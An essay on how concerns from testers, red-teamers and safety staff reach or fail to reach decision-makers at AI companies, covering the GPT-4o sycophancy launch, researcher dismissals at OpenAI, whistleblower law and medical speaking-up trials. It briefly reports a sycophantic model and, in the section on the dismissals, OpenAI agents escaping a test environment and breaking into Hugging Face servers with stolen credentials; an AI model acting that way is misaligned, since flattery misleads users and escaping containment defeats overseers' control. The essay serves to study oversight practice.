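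OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the company reviewed the update. OpenAI had run automated tests and an A/B test, which tried the update on a small number of users. Experienced staff had also talked to the model in sessions known informally as "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those impressions, but the positive signals from users led it to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

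Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A member of the team told the reporters that it had found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. But HH also did best in the user trials. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

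Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for him and his product team. The reporters do not name the person who made the final decision, so it is unclear whether Turley or someone else weighed the testers' view against the numbers, or whether anyone from Model Behavior was present.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true, since OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But if the testers discussed flattery among themselves and the decision-makers heard only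 that the model felt off, the warning lost its most useful detail before it reached them, and GPT-4o would be a case of some filtering as well as overruling.

### Why good test results misled OpenAI

OpenAI's usually sensible preference for measurements over impressions failed here because the user trial could not detect the flaw that bothered the testers. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its staff later concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The trial also measured what users liked, so a flattering model could be expected to do well.

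Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw in its behavior, and that expert testers object to 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Once they have objected, the chance of a flaw is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

The user trial then comes back positive. Managers believe that 90% of sound updates pass such a trial but only 30% of flawed ones do, so they revise the chance to

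(0.06 × 0.30) / (0.06 × 0.30 + 0.18 × 0.90) = 0.018 / 0.18 = 10%.

That is where they started, so the trial seems to have cancelled out the objection. But if the flaw is flattery, flawed updates may also pass 90% of the time. The trial then provides no evidence about the flaw, and the chance is still 25%. The managers in this example listened to the testers and weighed their objection, but they wrongly treated the trial as evidence against the flaw.

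### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training methods, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and guardrails. Later that week, the company announced that it would also explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of impressions even when user trials looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, run an early "alpha" phase for volunteers.

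The new tests should catch the same flaw if it returns. The commitment on testers' impressions is more important for candor, because it covers flaws nobody has written a test for. It is also vaguer, since OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to object, who would weigh their objections, or whether that person would read them in the testers' own words. A manager who wanted to launch could still decide that the objections were too weak.

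OpenAI made a similar trade-off when it withdrew the update. It went back to a version from late March, called GG, to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

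### How red-teamers' findings travel

A vibe check resembles a red-team debrief, where some findings are easier to pass on than others. If a red-teamer gets a model to write instructions for a weapon, anyone can read the transcript and try the same prompt. An impression that something is wrong is much harder to pass on, because the next person can't check it and may leave it out of a summary.

Such losses accumulate with each summary. If a debrief passes through three successive summaries, and each writer keeps a given doubt 80% of the time, the doubt has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of reaching the decision-maker. Testers could improve the odds by attaching a few typical conversations and an estimate of how often the behavior occurs. The decision-maker could also read the debrief itself or attend it, although attending might make the testers more guarded.

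Researchers know little about how this works at the leading AI companies. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study with 22 practitioners, notes that industry red-teaming often takes place in proprietary or confidential settings, which leaves few opportunities to observe it. The most relevant evidence comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. Eleven said testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. Fixing a serious problem that late requires expensive rework.

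Several interviewees described pressure from above. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. Another team tested weather-prediction software and paused the sensors linked to it. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the company's furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop. Red-teamers were also outranked in one government project, where six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

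This kind of pressure acts before anyone withholds, filters or overrules concerns. A red team that stops attacking finds fewer flaws, but can still be fully candid about those it has found. Comparing the testers' private judgments with their stated ones would not reveal the problem, because they can't withhold flaws they never found. Narrow assignments have a similar effect. One interviewee, who monitored a social media company's comment-writing AI, said his team's discussions never went beyond its assigned keywords.

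The study is small, and Ren and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to suggest others, which may have brought in people with similar grievances. Five participants were university researchers, and the leaders the testers criticized did not give their side. The interviews are good evidence that such pressure exists, but they can't show how often it changes a result or whether it is as common at OpenAI or Google.

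### Outside testers who want to be invited back

Outside red-teamers may depend on the company for their next contract, though not for promotion. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a company agrees to them or pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of negative results. Such testers have a reason to phrase a finding gently, or to leave out a hunch that might annoy the client, but this incentive doesn't establish that they do so.

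A report may also be mild because the evaluators had little chance to find problems, rather than because they withheld them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators typically get limited time, technical information and access to the model. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI agreed to further visits, and the investigation took six days.

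Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's do at Anthropic, may change how staff behave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that employees may censor themselves around an evaluator or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't observe. An outsider could therefore suppress candor much as an executive might. The researchers also expect staff to sometimes let slip concerns they have not raised with management.

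Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports, apart from a narrow right for the company to redact sensitive information. They also recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. These measures would make it harder to filter out evaluators' concerns. The company could still overrule those concerns, but it would have to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund administrator assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude. Evaluators would then have less reason to please the company to win repeat business.

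### Whether being overruled leads to silence

An employee whose warning has changed nothing may not bother with the next one. A simple model makes the reasoning clear. Someone speaks up if

p × B > C,

where p is the chance that speaking will change the decision, B is the good that the change would do, and C is the personal cost in time, goodwill or career prospects. Fear raises C, while futility lowers p. Being overruled can lower p even if nobody punishes the speaker, and it probably does so most when managers give no reason for their decision. On this account, a case of overruling this year can cause withholding the next.

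There is some evidence that this happened at Google. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents, reported that ethics staff now considered it futile to speak up. But the staff connected this to the priority Google was giving generative AI in general, not specifically to the Bard review. Their belief that speaking up was futile is also weaker evidence than a count of concerns they kept to themselves would be.

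Other events at Google could have produced the same discouragement. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the ethical AI team until Google pushed them out in 2020 and 2021, which more than a dozen current and former employees described as a turning point. Google had also restricted the mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice doubts. It said it wanted to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw the restrictions as a way to police speech. One former employee said that asking to work on fairness had hurt their performance review, so staff may have kept quiet out of fear as well as a sense of futility. Fox Business reports that Google also disbanded its Responsible Innovation group, which presumably left fewer people whose job was to object. With so many possible causes, any later fall in the number of objections would be hard to interpret.

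Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft also warned in writing about the chatbot for the company's Bing search engine, months before its February 2023 launch, according to Communications Today. The ethics team documented further concerns after the launch, and Microsoft laid the team off in mid-March. The company's chief responsible AI officer said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, but anyone who saw this could reasonably have concluded that objecting was useless and risky.

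There is no comparable evidence of later silence in the GPT-4o case. Some of the people who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, but a tester who avoids reporters may still be blunt in a launch review. In June 2025, when the head of safety systems gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users, employees sought him out to tell him how much the work mattered, and some offered to help. By then OpenAI had publicly admitted that the testers had noticed a real problem, which should have raised their estimate of p. The October push for more daily users may have lowered it again. If OpenAI has kept a count of testers' objections, comparing the numbers before and after the April launch would be a first check.

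## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, and the reporting channels open to AI staff

Employees judge the risk of speaking up partly by watching what happens to colleagues. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had mishandled sensitive information. The three denied it and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the misconduct occurred, and resolving that dispute wouldn't show whether OpenAI's staff have become less candid.

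### The two accounts

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

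Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays the Journal's account that the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group.

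Korbak had dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation, and according to the letter, he made every effort to follow the policies of the time. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and he added, "Talking to METR was my job."

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

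Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access. The department didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed in with hers. She accidentally opened a sensitive one and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

All three researchers denied being the source of a September article in The Information, a technology news outlet, about the supposedly harder-to-monitor design of OpenAI's Astra model. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

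OpenAI replied on October 9. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or disclose the specific reasons.

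The researchers admit some of the events. Wang opened the email, and Balesni shared documents outside the company. The dispute is mostly about whether they had permission. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company made up rules as the investigation went along. A dated copy of the policy and the messages in which managers approved or refused each contact could probably resolve much of this, but neither side has published them.

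OpenAI may have good reasons for not going into detail. The information might be secret, and employers are often wary of discussing former staff in public. A company that opens its systems to outside evaluators also needs to trust the employees who deal with them, so strict enforcement could be in the evaluators' interest too. But no one can check an accusation without specifics, and the employees who still do the same kind of work have the strongest reason to want those specifics.

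### Whether colleagues became afraid

The dismissals could discourage candor even if OpenAI's investigation was fair, because their effect depends on why the remaining staff think the three researchers were fired. Staff who think it was for safety work will probably be more careful about what they say. If staff instead believe the reason was leaking, some may feel freer to speak in meetings, because they can be more confident that their words won't end up in the press.

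Vague explanations make the first reaction more likely. An employee who knows only that two of METR's regular contacts are gone may stop talking to METR altogether, while one who knows that OpenAI forbids sending METR a certain type of document can avoid that and keep talking to METR. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, which the company could do without discussing anyone's conduct.

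The three researchers gave limited evidence that staff were afraid. They had already left OpenAI when they wrote that their former colleagues were "afraid to speak", and they gave no example of a concern that someone had kept back. Former colleagues may well have confided in them, since people will tell a friend who has left things they wouldn't tell a manager. Both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in how the public sees the dismissals.

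The letter is more useful as testimony about the period before the dismissals. The three wrote that until then they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. People with a grievance against an employer rarely praise it, so this claim deserves some weight, although the praise also sharpens the contrast with October. Wang was less complimentary in her own post on X, writing that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

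Fear of talking to outsiders also differs from fear of speaking in an internal review. A tester could stop returning METR's calls and still tell an executive that a model is too dangerous to release. Wang thinks staff will come to fear both, and embedded evaluators make that more plausible. On September 12, Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. When an evaluator sits in on a red-team debrief, anything staff say there is also said to an outside organization, which adds to the risk of self-censorship that Charnock and colleagues describe.

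### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned that same week. He had spent three and a half years at the company and worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough".

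In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports the staffer's complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is needed. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

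Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's harshest phrase in its headline. The argument that the press quoted concerns speed and care, although the phrase could easily sound like a second report of frightened staff when read next to the researchers' letter. Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". TechCrunch, whose coverage Bot Mutiny summarizes, reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

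A company could listen to every doubt its testers have and still release its models too quickly. Haste might also reduce candor, because a tester with two days to write a report will leave out suspicions that would take a week to check. The remedy for that would be a later deadline rather than an anonymous hotline.

Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved an Astra release that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Bad news could evidently still stop a launch there, which is some evidence against the bleakest view of the company. However, the bad news was a test result, so the case doesn't show whether a tester's hunch would have had the same effect.

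### What outsiders can infer

People have drawn strong conclusions from departures before. After a series of resignations from OpenAI in 2024, a commentary in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, discussed Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, three former employees who had called AI risk deadly serious. It argued that if they were being honest, their only reason to leave would be that OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

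That goes too far, because someone who takes the risk seriously might also leave to do more good elsewhere, to speak publicly, or after losing an argument about strategy. Even if the commentary was right about OpenAI's priorities, that would not show that staff had been hiding their opinions from management. People who resign in protest have often objected internally first.

An invented example shows how little a single public resignation says about a large company. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff. If the culture is open, each has a 1% chance per year of leaving with a public protest, and if the culture is fearful, the chance is 2%. The probability of at least one such departure in a year is then

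open: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%  
fearful: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

An outsider who starts with even odds between the two cultures should raise the probability of "fearful" to only about 53% after seeing one such departure. A sudden cluster of departures would be stronger evidence if they had separate causes. The assumption that fear leads to more public protests could also be wrong, because frightened people may leave quietly.

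Dismissals are at least as hard to interpret. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported an earlier case in 2024. OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one. It was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked. Two such episodes would fit either a company that enforces secrecy strictly or one that uses secrecy as a pretext. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treats employees who break the same rules but don't work on safety.

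Anonymous press interviews can provide details that reporters can check against documents, but they can't show how common a problem is, because reporters hear only from people willing to talk. A source's fear of being caught speaking to a reporter, as in the GPT-4o case, is also not evidence of a fear of speaking up in meetings.

OpenAI could find out much more by counting the written objections in each launch review before and after October 1, and comparing teams that work closely with outside evaluators with teams that don't. If objections fell mainly in the first group, the dismissals would be a likely cause. The comparison would be hard to interpret because the canceled launch, Robinson's essay and the promised access for evaluators all came within a few weeks of the dismissals.

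### OpenAI's own channel

On January 12, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which covers AI safety as well as breaches of law or company rules. An employee can go to a manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal team. Anyone who would rather not can use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that has run around the clock since April 2024. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle any report that alleges a violation of the law or company policy, and may share certain issues with the board's audit committee.

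The policy prohibits retaliation and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general. Outside these protected disclosures, current and former employees can't reveal trade secrets.

METR is not a government agency, so an employee who gives it confidential information has to rely on whatever permission OpenAI granted for that work. It therefore matters a great deal whether the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were clear. The security team's role in handling reports may also matter, since in many companies that team also investigates leaks. A tester who has discussed a danger with an outsider may hesitate to report it through a process that involves the security team.

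### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most staff who test models for dangerous abilities, but it excludes red-teamers who work as independent contractors.

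To qualify, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that an AI model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague covered by the act who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but the list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

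Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. It works in three steps:

1. The employee submits a report without giving a name. A good-faith belief in the danger or violation is enough.
2. The company updates the employee every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken. It therefore needs some way to write back to a person it can't identify, such as a web portal that issues case numbers.
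3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

The last step addresses the problem of rank by letting a complaint about the chief executive reach the board without going through the chief executive. The monthly updates make reporting seem less futile, since the employee at least learns whether anyone acted. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

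### The European rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3 of its safety and security chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one. For example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risk are independent enough to do so without bias. Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company doesn't retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities.

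This measure comes closer than SB 53 to covering what people say in meetings. But its indicators are joined by "and/or", so a signatory could point to some of them without ever running a survey. Even a survey in which 95% of staff feel comfortable raising concerns could miss the problem, because the other 5% may be the people with the most relevant expertise, such as virologists.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. It covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. The directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports internally. People can also report directly to the authorities, and the European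 AI Office, which oversees the makers of the largest models, accepts anonymous reports online. A tester in San Francisco could presumably write to the AI Office, but might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

### How much staff use the channels

OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many people have used the Integrity Line. California's SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymized totals of the reports received from covered employees. These totals will be hard to interpret, because staff at a company with no reports that year may have had nothing to report or may not have trusted the process.

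Outside ratings mostly measure companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition, published fifteen months before the dismissals, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publication lets staff and outsiders see what a company has promised. The index also considers each company's reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers, but outsiders learn about that record mainly from disputes that become public. A company whose staff stay silent could therefore look better than one whose staff complain publicly.

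Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on the pace of AI development, which is a large number of people to take a position on a sensitive subject. But Altman has also backed a call for the industry to slow down, so signing may not have felt like contradicting their CEO. It is also easier to sign a petition with hundreds of colleagues than to be the only person in a launch review who thinks the model is unsafe.

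### Disagreements too small to report

Suppose a draft risk report gives a 5% chance that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but one tester privately thinks the chance is 15%. The table compares this tester's situation with three more serious ones.

| What the employee believes | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 | EU whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its own framework requires | Covered | Covered | Possibly covered |
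| The model poses a specific danger of mass casualties | Covered | Covered | Covered if the company also breached the AI Act |
| The published risk report is misleading | Covered | Covered if the error is material and the company did not make it reasonably and in good faith | Possibly covered |
| The risk is 15%, not 5% | The employee can raise it, but the formal process handles violations | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |

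OpenAI's policy is the broadest, because employees can use it to raise any safety issue. But the compliance and legal teams are suited to finding out whether someone broke a rule. They can't easily judge whether 15% is a better estimate than 5%, and would probably have to ask the people who wrote the draft.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest difference between 5% and 15% will normally fall within that exception, so the ban would not normally help the tester. Even the Anthropic employee whose missing second answer became a "no" in the February risk report would have had trouble using the ban, since Anthropic could say that it had sincerely interpreted what the person meant.

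The timing doesn't suit a launch review either. A tester who files an anonymous report on Monday about a model due for release that Friday may wait a month for the first update, and the directors may not see the report until the end of the quarter. A formal report also turns a disagreement into something like an accusation. Most people would not accuse their colleagues of endangering the public over a difference of ten percentage points, especially if they suspect they might be wrong.

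The legal protections are strongest against punishments that leave a record, such as dismissal or demotion. A tester who speaks up in a meeting may be more worried about annoying a vice-president or being left out of the next review. It would be very hard to prove in court that a risk estimate caused either one.

The channels could still affect meetings. A manager who knows that a tester can go to the attorney general has a reason to listen first, and a tester who knows this may feel safer being blunt. But neither SB 53 nor the EU's whistleblower law requires a company to ask each reviewer for an estimate, or to record estimates that differ from its conclusion. Aviation's confidential reporting system and the US nuclear regulator's procedures for named dissent were designed to collect concerns that fall well short of an accusation, and AI companies could adopt similar arrangements without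 waiting for a new law.

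## Simulated operations in which the senior doctor's behavior was varied

Medical researchers have tested how a senior person affects candor in the moment by staging operations in which a senior doctor deliberately makes a mistake. Because the researchers planted the mistake, they know exactly what a candid junior should object to. The senior doctor is always present and only that doctor's behavior changes, so these trials are better evidence of cause and effect than anything AI companies have published.

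### An encouraging surgeon and a discouraging one

*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) reports the clearest of these trials. Fifty-five medical students learned two basic steps, burning tissue and then cutting it, on a simulator for keyhole surgery. Each student then helped a senior surgeon remove a fallopian tube in a simulated operation.

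The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to a surgeon who followed an encouraging script, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 were assigned to a surgeon who followed a discouraging script and said, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operations were otherwise identical. At one point the surgeon told the student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and didn't cut.

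In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, but with so few students, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points. The two groups had similar personality test results, levels of training and proportions of men and women, so the encouraged group doesn't seem to have been bolder to begin with.

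The trial had no neutral group, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. If 75% of students would have objected to a surgeon who said nothing, the harm came almost entirely from discouragement, and a company would mainly need to stop executives from shutting people down. If only 35% would have objected, encouragement made most of the difference, and executives would need to ask for objections. The discouraging surgeon also told students not to ask questions, so some may have stayed quiet out of obedience rather than fear. Few executives would be so blunt in a launch review. In a message before Google released Bard, Kent Walker reportedly combined encouragement and discouragement by asking for concerns and telling people to get in line.

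### Weaker results in anesthesia

Trials with anesthesia trainees have been less encouraging. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had explicitly refused one for religious reasons. Most trainees complied, and most didn't question the order even when the researchers had set up a non-hierarchical team.

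The order to give blood may not have been wrong enough for a good test. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness with severe, life-threatening bleeding. In a letter to the journal, *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses*, Dolenska (2013) pointed out that under UK law a refusal of life-sustaining treatment has to be in writing, signed before a witness, and explicit that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk. Without such a document, doctors must act in the patient's best interests, and Dolenska couldn't tell whether the simulated notes included one. Daniel Nethercott, another anesthetist, recalled a real case in which a Jehovah's Witness bled to death after childbirth. The staff honored her refusal, but they hotly debated giving her blood during the emergency and for some time afterwards. A trainee who gave the blood in the simulation may have been deferring to the supervisor or may have agreed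 with the order.

In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) put 34 trainees through a simulated airway emergency with a consultant, a senior specialist who was secretly working with the researchers and made clearly wrong decisions. The consultant followed either a strict script or an open, inclusive one. Trainees had four chances to object, and raters scored how effectively they did so. The median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

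This trial is only weak evidence that the consultant's manner makes no difference, because it was small and scores varied a lot between trainees. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that a trial this size would detect a real half-point difference only about one time in five. The result leans in the same direction as the surgeon trial. But the researchers judged that trainees failed to challenge their seniors effectively, so an open manner was not enough to solve the problem.

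The surgeon trial may have produced a much bigger gap because its scripts gave students explicit instructions on whether to speak, while a strict or friendly manner is only a hint. The two trials also measured different things. Students in the surgeon trial only had to question one instruction and not cut, while the anesthesia raters judged the quality of the challenge, so a trainee who voiced a doubt timidly would have scored low.

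### Training the people who should object

Hospitals often try to train staff to speak up instead of changing how senior doctors behave. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested a 50-minute workshop during a mandatory course for practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Thirty-five of them took the workshop before a simulated case and 36 took it afterwards. In the case, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist each caused one problem. The workshop made no significant difference to how participants responded to any of the three problems.

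These anesthesiologists had finished their training, and the nurse and the colleague presumably didn't outrank them, so fear of a superior can't be the whole explanation. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* lists the five hurdles participants mentioned most often: uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience, and the repercussions they expected. Only the last is plainly fear. A workshop that teaches people how to phrase an objection can't remove their uncertainty about whether there is a problem.

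Other training has worked better. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) found that residents taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents with general teamwork training. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia* describes verbal and nonverbal cues that seemed to get a consultant's attention in a simulation, and argues that doctors can learn them.

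*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) concludes from a hospital project with nursing staff that training alone may not be enough. The project gave staff a simpler procedure for passing concerns upwards, which appeared to help, but the evidence came from a voluntary survey. The researchers also warned that some staff may hold back even where a hospital has taken a strong stance against retaliation.

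| Trial | Who could object | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzallo Salazar and colleagues | 55 medical students | The surgeon's script | 82% spoke up when encouraged, 30% when discouraged |
| Sydor and colleagues | Anesthesia trainees | How hierarchical the team was | Most didn't question the order, even in the non-hierarchical team |
| Friedman and colleagues (2015) | 34 anesthesia trainees | The consultant's manner | Median score of 3.5 with the open consultant, 3.0 with the strict one; not significant |
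| Raemer and colleagues | 71 practicing anesthesiologists | A workshop on speaking up | No significant difference |
| Friedman and colleagues (2017) | Anesthesia residents | Training in challenging a supervisor | Better than general teamwork training |

The evidence doesn't yet show that changing the senior person's behavior works better than training the junior, though comparing the first and fourth rows might suggest it. Each approach has succeeded in one trial and had disappointing results in another, and the successes involved different people facing different problems.

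There are still reasons to expect that changing senior people's behavior would do more for candor than training juniors to speak up. In a simple model, someone speaks up if p × B > C, where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is the benefit of changing it, and C is the harm to the speaker. An encouraging senior person can raise p and lower C. Training mostly affects how well juniors speak once they have decided to, and it leaves them to take the risk. There are also fewer senior people to reach, since one executive may hear from dozens of testers. A trial could settle the matter by assigning people to four groups, pairing training or no training with an encouraging or a neutral senior person.

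### Why more reports can mean more candor

Outside a simulation, nobody knows how many mistakes there were to report. Amy Edmondson, the Harvard researcher most closely associated with psychological safety, ran into this problem early in her career. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, two medical professors, Lucien Leape and David Bates, invited her to join a study of drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors.

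By contrast, Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that across eight hospital units, the rate of detected errors was higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. She reasoned that this rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

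Some invented numbers show how misleading a count of reports can be. A well-led unit makes 20 errors in a month and its staff report 80% of them. A badly led unit makes 30 and its staff report 30%. The counts are then

well led: 20 × 0.80 = 16 reports  
badly led: 30 × 0.30 = 9 reports.

An administrator who looked only at the reports would think the first unit was nearly twice as dangerous, though it made a third fewer errors.

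Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson's explanation is not the only possible one. For example, good managers might run the units with the most complicated patients. But her reasoning applies to any count of voluntary reports, including the written objections in an AI company's launch reviews. If objections double after a company changes its rules, its staff may have become more candid or its models may have become more dangerous. The company could avoid this ambiguity by copying the surgeons and planting a known flaw in a practice review, then counting how many testers report it.

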